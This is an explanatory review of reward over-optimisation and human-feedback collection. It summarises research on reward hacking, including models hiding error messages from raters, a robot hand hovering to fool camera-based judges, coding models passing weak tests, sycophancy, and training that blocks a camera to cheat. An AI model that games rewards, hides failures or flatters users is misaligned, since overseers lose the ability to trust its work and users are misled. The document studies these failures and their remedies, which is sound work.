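where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for different outputs have moved from the old model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of 100 replies has a KL of about 3.6. The idea behind the penalty is that a reward model is most accurate on the kinds of reply it learned from, so a model that still writes such replies should get sensible scores.

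Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, and the error distribution above shows why. Errors greater than 1,000 affect one reply in a million and average 2,000. If training makes such replies appear five times in every thousand, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL is only about 0.04, because the other 995 replies in every thousand are the same as before. If training instead favours errors greater than a million, they need to appear in only five replies in a million to raise the average reward by the same 10, and the KL falls to about 0.00007. With rarer and larger errors, a model can raise its average reward by any amount while the KL stays close to zero and its typical reply does not improve.

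A hard cap on KL does not solve this. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under such a cap, a system whose reward is already large would gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other replies. Capping the reward works better because it limits how much any single reply can add. But this can distort targets whose true values are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

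Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for such errors, one with about 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then ran a search program to find inputs with unusually high scores. A chat model that produced the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Picking the best of several ordinary replies gains far more reward per unit of KL.

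This is fairly reassuring about those two models, but they are small and old, and no search can cover every possible input. Light tails are also not enough by themselves, because the proof that light-tailed error does little harm requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad replies perfectly but make large errors, in both directions, on replies within one unit of the average. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality. Yet if they were large enough, nearly all the highest scores would go to middling replies with large errors in their favour, and the top-scoring reply's true quality couldn't rise much above one unit, however many replies the company chose from.

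### Targets that leave something out

A measure can differ from the goal because of random error, or because it omits part of the goal, as the bonus did in Holmström and Milgrom's model. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved what happens when a system optimises an incomplete measure for long enough.

Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. It makes these assumptions:

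- People are better off with more of any attribute, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The target rewards every attribute that it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The system keeps going until it has pushed the target as high as it can.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the target, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the target includes. The target would then rise, so the state would not be final.

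Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system and four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the target, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

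| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target works well at first because the ranking starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, so trading some diversity for revenue is worthwhile. After the midpoint, the same trade does harm. The target doesn't change at that point, so a designer who watched only the target would see steady progress from 6 to 14.1.

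A second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes total value below any chosen level if large changes in any direction are eventually impossible or undesirable, and if an attribute omitted from the measure has a low enough minimum.

### Updating the target

People can avoid this outcome in the model by changing the target during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value people gain per unit of resources spent on it. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are scarce, so they have the highest sensitivity and belong in the target. At the midpoint, all four attributes have equal sensitivity, so the designers should stop there. If the system overshoots, they should switch the target to diversity and well-being.

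In general, each round makes things better if the target always contains the most sensitive attributes and people update it before the system has moved too far. This continues until the most sensitive attribute outside the target is worth as much as those inside it. To reach the best possible state, the system must also hold every omitted attribute constant during each round, and the target must contain both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

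This gives a mathematical reason for having a revision loop, but the conditions are demanding. The system must not waste resources, since otherwise it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the target, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adds a more basic objection: people need to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them. If the recommender's designers could measure well-being that precisely, they could have included it in the target.

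A weaker version of the advice is still useful. The telephone company may not be able to quantify how well customers understand their bills, but it could learn from a few dozen interviews that confusion about bills has become the main problem. It could then shift the target towards clear explanations, even with a crude measure, and review the target a few months later.

### When the omission does no harm

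Neth also argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem does not quite identify when optimisation hurts. In his example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), a total of 6, people end up worse off. If it started at (2, 2), a total of 4, they end up slightly better off, even though the target left out beauty. The damage was limited because beauty could not fall below zero.

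The theorem's condition is also too strict because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. A system can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler test, which applies to any attribute that the target omits and that is not already at its minimum. The target fails if every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If a system pushes a failing target all the way to its maximum, people will end up worse off than if they had done nothing. A university department that rewards only the number of publications has a failing target if no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant. The billing assistant's target would fail if it omitted accuracy, because no amount of speed or charm makes up for answers that are never right.

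Designers could realistically use the test before training begins, because they only have to compare the present with some bad possibilities, not put exact numbers on value. However, all these results concern the end of the process, so they don't show how soon the decline begins. A system that stops early may never reach that decline.

### When a measure can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a measure exists that is safe however strongly it is optimised. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure in a way that does not serve the goal. They call a measure unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the average score on the measure while lowering the average score on the goal.

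This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose three versions of the billing assistant have these averages:

| Version | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The measure ranks the three versions in the right order, so a company that only chooses among them can rely on it. But suppose a system can also behave like A half the time and like C the other half. Switching from B to this mixture raises the average score on the measure from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the average score on the goal from 2 to 1.5.

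Skalse and colleagues prove that for any system that can mix its behaviours freely, an unhackable measure must either rank every mixture exactly as the goal does or be useless because it gives everything the same score. With a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable measures always exist, as with the three versions in the table.

Under this strict definition, a measure counts as hackable if a harmful move exists anywhere, even if the harm is tiny and no training process would ever find the move. Most hackable measures are therefore still usable. A measure may be good enough for choosing among five finished versions but unsafe as a reward in training, because training can reach many more kinds of behaviour.

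### Measuring the rise and fall

These theorems don't show what happens to real language models under ordinary amounts of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurement of this in 2022. They needed to know the true quality of an enormous number of replies, and asking people would have cost too much. Instead, they treated the scores from a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. They called it the gold model.

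The gold model compared pairs of replies, as human raters would, and produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used 90 per cent of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's replies against each small reward model, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which means generating n replies and choosing the one with the highest score. They checked the results with the gold model.

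The small model's score kept climbing as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. The coefficient α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both coefficients depend on the method, the size of the reward model and its training data. The second formula is unreliable when d is very close to zero.

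For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. A company would reach this peak by choosing from about 1,400 replies.

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, stopping at 100 replies or continuing to 60,000 loses only about 6 per cent of the best possible score. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again for illustration, the model's gold score peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is about 12.2.

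Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and more training data generally helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

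The fall in the gold score also helps show why the measure failed. If independent, normal error were the only problem, true quality would have kept rising with the measured score, as it did in the best-of-100 example. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, in which optimisation produced replies unlike those the reward model had learned from. Kwa and colleagues, who found light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, suggest a compatible explanation, that the replies a reward model greatly overrates also tend to have lower true quality.

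The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so its curves leave out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want. In the published version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that their method gives only a lower bound on the size of the problem, and that it probably underestimates the problem more as the small reward model gets closer in size to the gold model.

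### What later work changed

Researchers have since tried several ways of delaying the peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists larger language models, different optimisers, constraints during training, and ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models so that a reply has to score well on all of them. It also covers direct alignment methods, which train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods still over-optimise, but they make it easier to fix the KL in advance. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the book, considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model.

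Another option is online RLHF, which collects fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under their reinforcement learning formula, dividing training into k rounds and training a new reward model for each would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. At the illustrative peak above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score from about 1.8 to 3.0. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Nobody had checked these assumptions, so the size of the gain is doubtful, but some gain is plausible because raters get to judge the newer replies.

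The main weakness of the 2022 results today is probably that they don't cover adversarial failure, in which a model manipulates its reward. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models were. Neth cites studies in which newer language models hack their rewards in coding tasks and hide it. A smooth curve fitted to GPT-3-era models is therefore weak evidence about how a current model will behave when it finds a loophole in its grader.

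### How much optimisation is safe?

If true quality rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for when to stop that doesn't require seeing the goal. It treats the measure and the goal as directions in the space of possible behaviours, and assumes that the maximum angle between them is known. Training first moves the system's behaviour in the measure's direction. When the behaviour reaches the limits of what the system can do, it has to turn and follow those limits, which may take it away from the goal.

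Suppose the goal's direction is within 30 degrees of the measure's. As long as training moves within 60 degrees of the measure's direction, it must be within 90 degrees of the goal's, so it can't be making things worse. The rule is to stop once training turns more than 60 degrees from the measure's direction. But a designer who knows little about the goal has to assume a wide angle between the two, and may then stop long before training would have done any harm.

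Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation instead of an angle. They use a definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in which the measure and the goal have a correlation of r across the behaviour of some existing system, called the reference. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the measure leads to a worse result on the goal than the reference achieved. Since many different goals would fit the same correlation, Liu and colleagues train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their guarantee is

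real gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where P is the gain on the measure, in standard deviations, and D measures how much the new system's behaviour differs from the reference. (D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the new system often does things that the reference rarely did.)

The best-of-n example shows how strict this requirement is. When the goal and the error have equal variance, the measure and the goal have a correlation of about 0.71. The table gives gains in standard deviations, first for independent normal error and then for the worst-case goal with the same correlation to the measure.

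| Replies to choose from | Gain on the measure | Real gain, independent error | Real gain, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −2.86 |

By itself, even a correlation of 0.71 guarantees a gain only up to the best of about 12 replies. Beyond that, the replies with the very highest scores might do worse on the goal, and the reference has produced too few of them for the correlation to rule this out. To select from more replies with any confidence, the company needs to learn more about the errors, for example by having an auditor check a sample of replies from the top 1 per cent of scores.

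Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and a tomato-watering game, and on a language model trained with RLHF. Their method did better in the worst case than the earlier one from Laidlaw and colleagues, and remained competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference. But the method needs a value for r, which designers can only estimate, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. The method also gives no guarantee for behaviour that the reference never produced.

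Neth prefers a remedy that requires less mathematics. People optimise the best target available, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better target. They don't have to measure the goal exactly, but they do have to know whether things are getting better or worse, which can be difficult. The harm may appear months later, as when customers discover a billing error at the end of a contract, or the decline may have an unrelated cause. For example, a price rise could increase complaints while the assistant was improving. The company would need an A/B test to find out whether the price or the assistant was responsible. If it was the assistant, the company would have to stop the new version even though its scores were still rising.

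## How is feedback collected from people, and what does it miss?

Most of the checks described so far eventually need a person to judge an output. Developers decide what that person sees, what question the person answers and when. These decisions affect what the system learns and which mistakes the person is likely to overlook.

### Forms of feedback

The table compares seven forms of feedback that the telephone company could collect for its billing assistant.

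| Form | What the person does | What the learner gets | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good reply | A complete example to imitate | Slow, skilled work; gives no information about worse replies |
| Rating | Scores a reply from 1 to 5 | A rough level of quality | Quick, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two replies | An order, without a distance | Quick, but both replies may be bad |
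| Correction | Edits the faulty part | The place of the error and a fix for it | Slower; the rater has to know the right answer |
| Written critique | Explains what is wrong | Reasons | Slow; developers must turn the text into a score or a better reply |
| Expert rubric | Lists what a good reply must contain, with points for each item | A standard that works for many replies | Expensive to write and cheap to reuse; ignores whatever the list omits |
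| Signal from use | Clicks a thumb, calls back or leaves | The reaction of the person who had the problem | Almost free, but early, and many people never click |

Developers rely heavily on comparisons, even though a choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information and a demonstration may run to hundreds of words. In their 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun explain that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone and creativity also have no single correct example to copy. Developers therefore usually train a model on demonstrations first, to give it a reasonable style, and then use comparisons to improve it.

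Companies also combine several forms of feedback in one task. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors judge ChatGPT's replies. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Writing the summary makes the contractor think about the request before seeing how well each reply is written. The work also puts users' privacy at risk, because their conversations can include personal details. OpenAI withholds usernames and filters the text, but concedes that some details get through.

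With rubrics, experts write grading criteria in advance instead of rating each reply. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. An AI grader then applies the criteria to any number of new replies. Physicians who rated replies directly would have to start again with each new model.

### Turning choices into rewards

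A reward model has to output a number, but a comparison only records which reply won. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Solving for the lead gives

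r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 75 per cent of raters prefer A, the lead is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. At 90 per cent the lead is about 2.2, and at 99 per cent it is about 4.6. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Comparisons can't show whether the better reply is good enough to send, because adding 10 to every reward would leave every probability unchanged. If the assistant gives two wrong accounts of a late fee, raters will still pick one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. The company needs a rating, a correction or an audit to find out that both were wrong.

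### Careless raters and real disagreement

Suppose reply A states what the customer owes in one line, reply B explains every charge, and 75 per cent of choices favour A. At least three different groups of raters could produce this result:

- All the raters have the same mild preference for A, and each picks it three times out of four.
- Half the raters always pick A, and the other half click at random. The total is 50 per cent plus half of 50 per cent.
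- Three-quarters of the raters always want the short reply, and a quarter always want the explanation.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.1 in both cases, but the company should respond to them differently. If half the raters are careless, A is probably better for everyone and its true lead is much larger than 1.1. If the raters really disagree, a system that always sends A will give a quarter of its customers the answer they like less, so it should perhaps ask customers which kind of answer they want.

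The company could distinguish these cases by showing each rater the same pair again some days later.

| Raters | Choices for A | Raters who choose the same reply twice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mild preference | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half careless | 75% | 75% |
| Real disagreement | 75% | 100% |

In the last column, we assume that raters don't remember their first answers and that their tastes haven't changed. Real groups of raters are likely to show a mix of all three patterns, so the company would also want to know who the raters are and why they chose as they did.

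Statisticians have extended the formula to allow for some of this. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that give each rater a reliability β and multiply the difference in rewards by it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

For a rater with reliability β = 2, a 75 per cent preference implies a lead of only 0.55. Developers can't separate β from the lead using one rater's choices, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same probabilities. They need several raters to judge the same replies, and even then they have to fix one rater's reliability as the unit.

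A single β per person is a crude measure of reliability. Someone who worked in a billing department may judge answers about tariffs well and condolences badly, so newer models let reliability vary with the subject or the rater's background. Others fit a separate reward for each person or group. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the choice between these models as secondary to deciding what to estimate. That could be an average preference, a group's preference, an individual's, or a compromise that no group finds very bad. Collecting more comparisons can't settle what to estimate, because that depends on whose interests the system should serve.

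### Which comparisons to ask for

Raters' time is expensive, so developers try to spend it on informative questions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information in a comparison is proportional to

P × (1 − P) × (difference between the replies)²

where the difference is in the features that the reward model uses. When P is 50 per cent, the first two factors multiply to 0.25. When P is 99 per cent they multiply to about 0.01, so the comparison is worth roughly a twenty-fifth as much. But two copies of the same reply also have a P of 50 per cent, and comparing them teaches nothing because the difference is zero. The best pairs differ a lot and are still hard to call.

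The choice of rater also matters. In the version with β, information rises with β², so on a near-tie one rater with twice the usual reliability provides as much information as four ordinary raters. The company should hire that rater for the hard pairs even at three times the usual price. On easy pairs, where nearly everyone picks the same reply, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

Liu, Shi and Sun review several methods that choose comparisons, raters or both in this way. Many of the methods that choose raters assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject. Methods that calculate the best set of questions in advance often depend on simplified approximations to the reward model, and researchers haven't fully studied how well these approximations work for large neural networks. A program that selects pairs with a P near 50 per cent may also spend much of its budget on disputes that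 further votes can't resolve, because those pairs include the ones on which people disagree.

### Judging steps or results

When a task takes several steps, raters can judge the final result or each step. Suppose the billing assistant works out a part-month charge by counting the days, finding the daily rate and adding tax. A rater who checks only the total will pass a reply in which two errors cancel out. If the total is wrong, the rater's verdict doesn't show which step to change. Feedback on each step reveals errors that cancel out and shows which step to change, but it takes longer and the rater has to follow the working.

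The clearest comparisons between feedback on results and feedback on steps come from mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on results produced about as many correct final answers as feedback on steps, with less labelling. Sound reasoning behind those answers required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgements of single steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other. The two models learned from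 different sets of solutions, so the type of feedback may explain only part of the gap.

A competent rater can usually tell whether a step in mathematics is valid. In many other tasks, a step's value depends on what happens later, and a rater may reject a good step because it looks odd. Rewarding results avoids this problem and lets a system find methods that no rater would have thought of, though some of those methods will be ways of cheating.

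### Approval without later rewards

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method for preventing multi-step cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. Suppose the billing assistant could turn off satisfaction surveys for customers who seem angry. Doing so would earn nothing at first, but the average satisfaction score would then rise, and training would reinforce turning the surveys off.

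MONA removes this connection. An overseer, who may be a person or a program, considers each action's likely long-term effects and immediately gives the action an approval score. The system learns to maximise approval over only the next h steps, so when h is 1 it considers only the current action. If it turns off the surveys, it receives only the overseer's score for that action, and the higher satisfaction that follows adds nothing. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, if the overseer can see in advance that they are worthwhile.

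Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined one of the method's original tests. In a simulated world of 16 squares, a system has to put an item into a box while a camera watches. If it blocks the camera first, it can score twice. Heath reports these results:

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
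| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the method's inventors released. Heath confirmed that the data match the inventors' published claim, but did not repeat the training. The overseer in the second row also had exact information about which actions were best, which no human rater has.

Heath's own experiments replaced this overseer with two small models. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions. The best run never cheated, but it seldom did the task either, which left it little opportunity to cheat, so the third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in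 the original work, and ran most settings only once.

The inventors also expected MONA's protection to weaken as approval depends more on the results a system achieves. If the overseer approves whatever has led to high satisfaction scores, training reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also does not prevent the system from fooling the overseer with a single action.

### What raters cannot see

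An early experiment in learning from comparisons shows how an action can fool raters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that in a flat video it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

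Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of raters who see only part of what happened. They point out that ChatGPT users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model has read. In their main example, an assistant tries to install software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or broke something and hid the errors.

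Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If the user sees an error message, they value the result at −5. If they see nothing and think there is an 80 per cent chance that the computer is untouched, they value the result at

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value by 4 without changing the real value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the user would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98 per cent of the time, so training would reinforce hiding errors. A user who always assumed the worst when the screen was blank would not reward this behaviour.

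Lang and colleagues distinguish two failures. In deceptive inflation, a system makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding an error. In overjustification, it sacrifices some real value to make good work look good, for example by filling the screen with long logs to reassure a doubtful user. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and RLHF produces behaviour that isn't truly the best, then at least one of these failures is present. The proof assumes that raters judge consistently according to their beliefs, which most people don't do.

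If developers knew exactly what raters saw and believed, they could sometimes infer the true values from the raters' choices. In other cases, several sets of values would fit the same choices, and developers could not tell which was right however many comparisons they collected. Developers rarely know what raters believe, so it is usually more practical to show raters more information. The telephone company can display the customer's actual bill next to the reply, along with a record of whether the assistant issued the refund it mentions. This takes longer to read, and a rater in a hurry may not look at it.

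### Wrong answers that look right

Sometimes raters have all the information they need but not enough time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes this worse. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Each answer came with an argument, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes each to judge short programs, and could run their own tests.

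The researchers compared two small models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public website and one on judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
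|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the share of correct answers. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, while the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' tests but failed more thorough ones. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

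These results attracted a lot of attention, but they now look like much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. For example, the software truncated about 35 per cent of the programming prompts before the model saw them. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to solve it, so persuasion may be the only way to raise its reward. They also repeated the reading experiment with general preferences. With a newer model and some small fixes, the reward hacking disappeared. When they fixed the main bugs as well, training appeared to make answers much more accurate.

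Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their work removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people in practice. The figures from before RLHF are less affected, because those models had learned only by imitating examples. Careful, paid raters with three minutes to check a long passage accepted more than 40 per cent of those models' wrong answers. A reward model trained on these raters' judgements will learn many of their mistakes.

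One remedy is to give people more time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, which suggests that people can do the task well with enough time. The telephone company could have most replies checked quickly and a small random sample checked slowly by several people. If the quick and slow verdicts often differ, the quick ones aren't good enough to train on.

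### How much experts help

Even expert raters can be inconsistent. Ou, Buschek and colleagues found this in *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (2022), when two professional 3D artists used the researchers' system at work for three months. The system simplified digital models of objects by removing some of the small flat faces that make up their surfaces. It showed an artist four versions, the artist scored each from 1 to 5, and the system used the scores to produce four more.

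The artists asked for further versions in 134 sessions, and only 16 of these ended with a result that satisfied them. In a laboratory study with 20 people, most of them beginners, 97 of 200 sessions ended well. The beginners worked on simpler objects and seemed easier to please, so the comparison doesn't show that experts make worse raters. But the researchers found specific errors in the artists' scores. One artist gave two identical versions of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He explained that his scores depended on what he had seen before and that he sometimes changed his goal. In another case, an artist gave top marks to a wheel whose back was badly damaged, because the screen showed it from the front.

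The second artist was an expert but still had a poor view. For such cases, Ou and colleagues suggest highlighting what has changed between versions. To make scores more consistent, they suggest keeping earlier results on screen for comparison and occasionally repeating an old item. A rater who scores a repeated item differently may have been careless or may have changed their mind for a good reason, and the telephone company would have to ask the rater to find out which.

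Experts have the greatest advantage when people without training wouldn't notice a mistake, such as a reply that misstates a consumer's legal rights. But a billing specialist may be a worse judge than a customer of whether a reply is easy to understand, because the specialist already knows what a part-month charge is.

### Flattery and delayed feedback

People may also rate a bad answer highly because they enjoy it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparison data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a mistaken belief to one that corrected it. Wen and colleagues note that the researchers had instructed a model to be deceptive for the human test. That test therefore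 shows that people can prefer a flattering reply, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects users in two later studies with 1,604 participants. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Thumbs-up clicks from these users would have rewarded the version that served them worse, which is the weakness OpenAI identified in its GPT-4o update.

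One remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the response. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief has less reason to enjoy hearing it confirmed, and Cox describes contractors who are instructed to look for sycophancy. But an outsider doesn't know whether the advice worked. Another remedy is to ask the user after the consequences are known.

Suppose two versions of an assistant handle disputed charges. One promises a £20 refund that never arrives, and the other explains that only £8 is due and pays it. Immediately after the chat, 90 per cent of customers might approve of the first version and 70 per cent of the second. After the next bill, approval might be 20 and 75 per cent, so delayed feedback would reverse the ranking.

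Waiting a month for every score would make training very slow. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to generate a plausible outcome for each piece of advice, such as what happened after a shopper bought a recommended product. The evaluator gave feedback only after seeing this outcome. Models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often, and satisfied them more, than models trained on immediate feedback. The tests involved fairly simple consultations about products, restaurants and courses, where the outcome soon becomes clear. In fields such as medicine or law, a simulated outcome could be wrong in ways that nobody notices.

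Real delayed feedback also has gaps, because customers who have left are unlikely to answer the company's survey. The company can fill some of these gaps by checking its own records for the refund and by surveying a random sample of customers instead of waiting for volunteers.

### Paying for care

All of these remedies rely on raters making an effort. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one said it happens "all the time". A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. All four were anonymous, and nobody has published a figure for how common either practice is.

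Unreliable raters shrink the lead that the formula gives the preferred reply. Suppose careful raters prefer reply A to reply B 90 per cent of the time, which gives A a lead of 2.2. If a fifth of the raters instead answer at random, A wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of comparisons, and its lead falls to 1.5. If that fifth reverse their true preferences, A wins 74 per cent and leads by 1.0. A still leads in both cases, and the company can recover some of the lost precision by collecting more comparisons.

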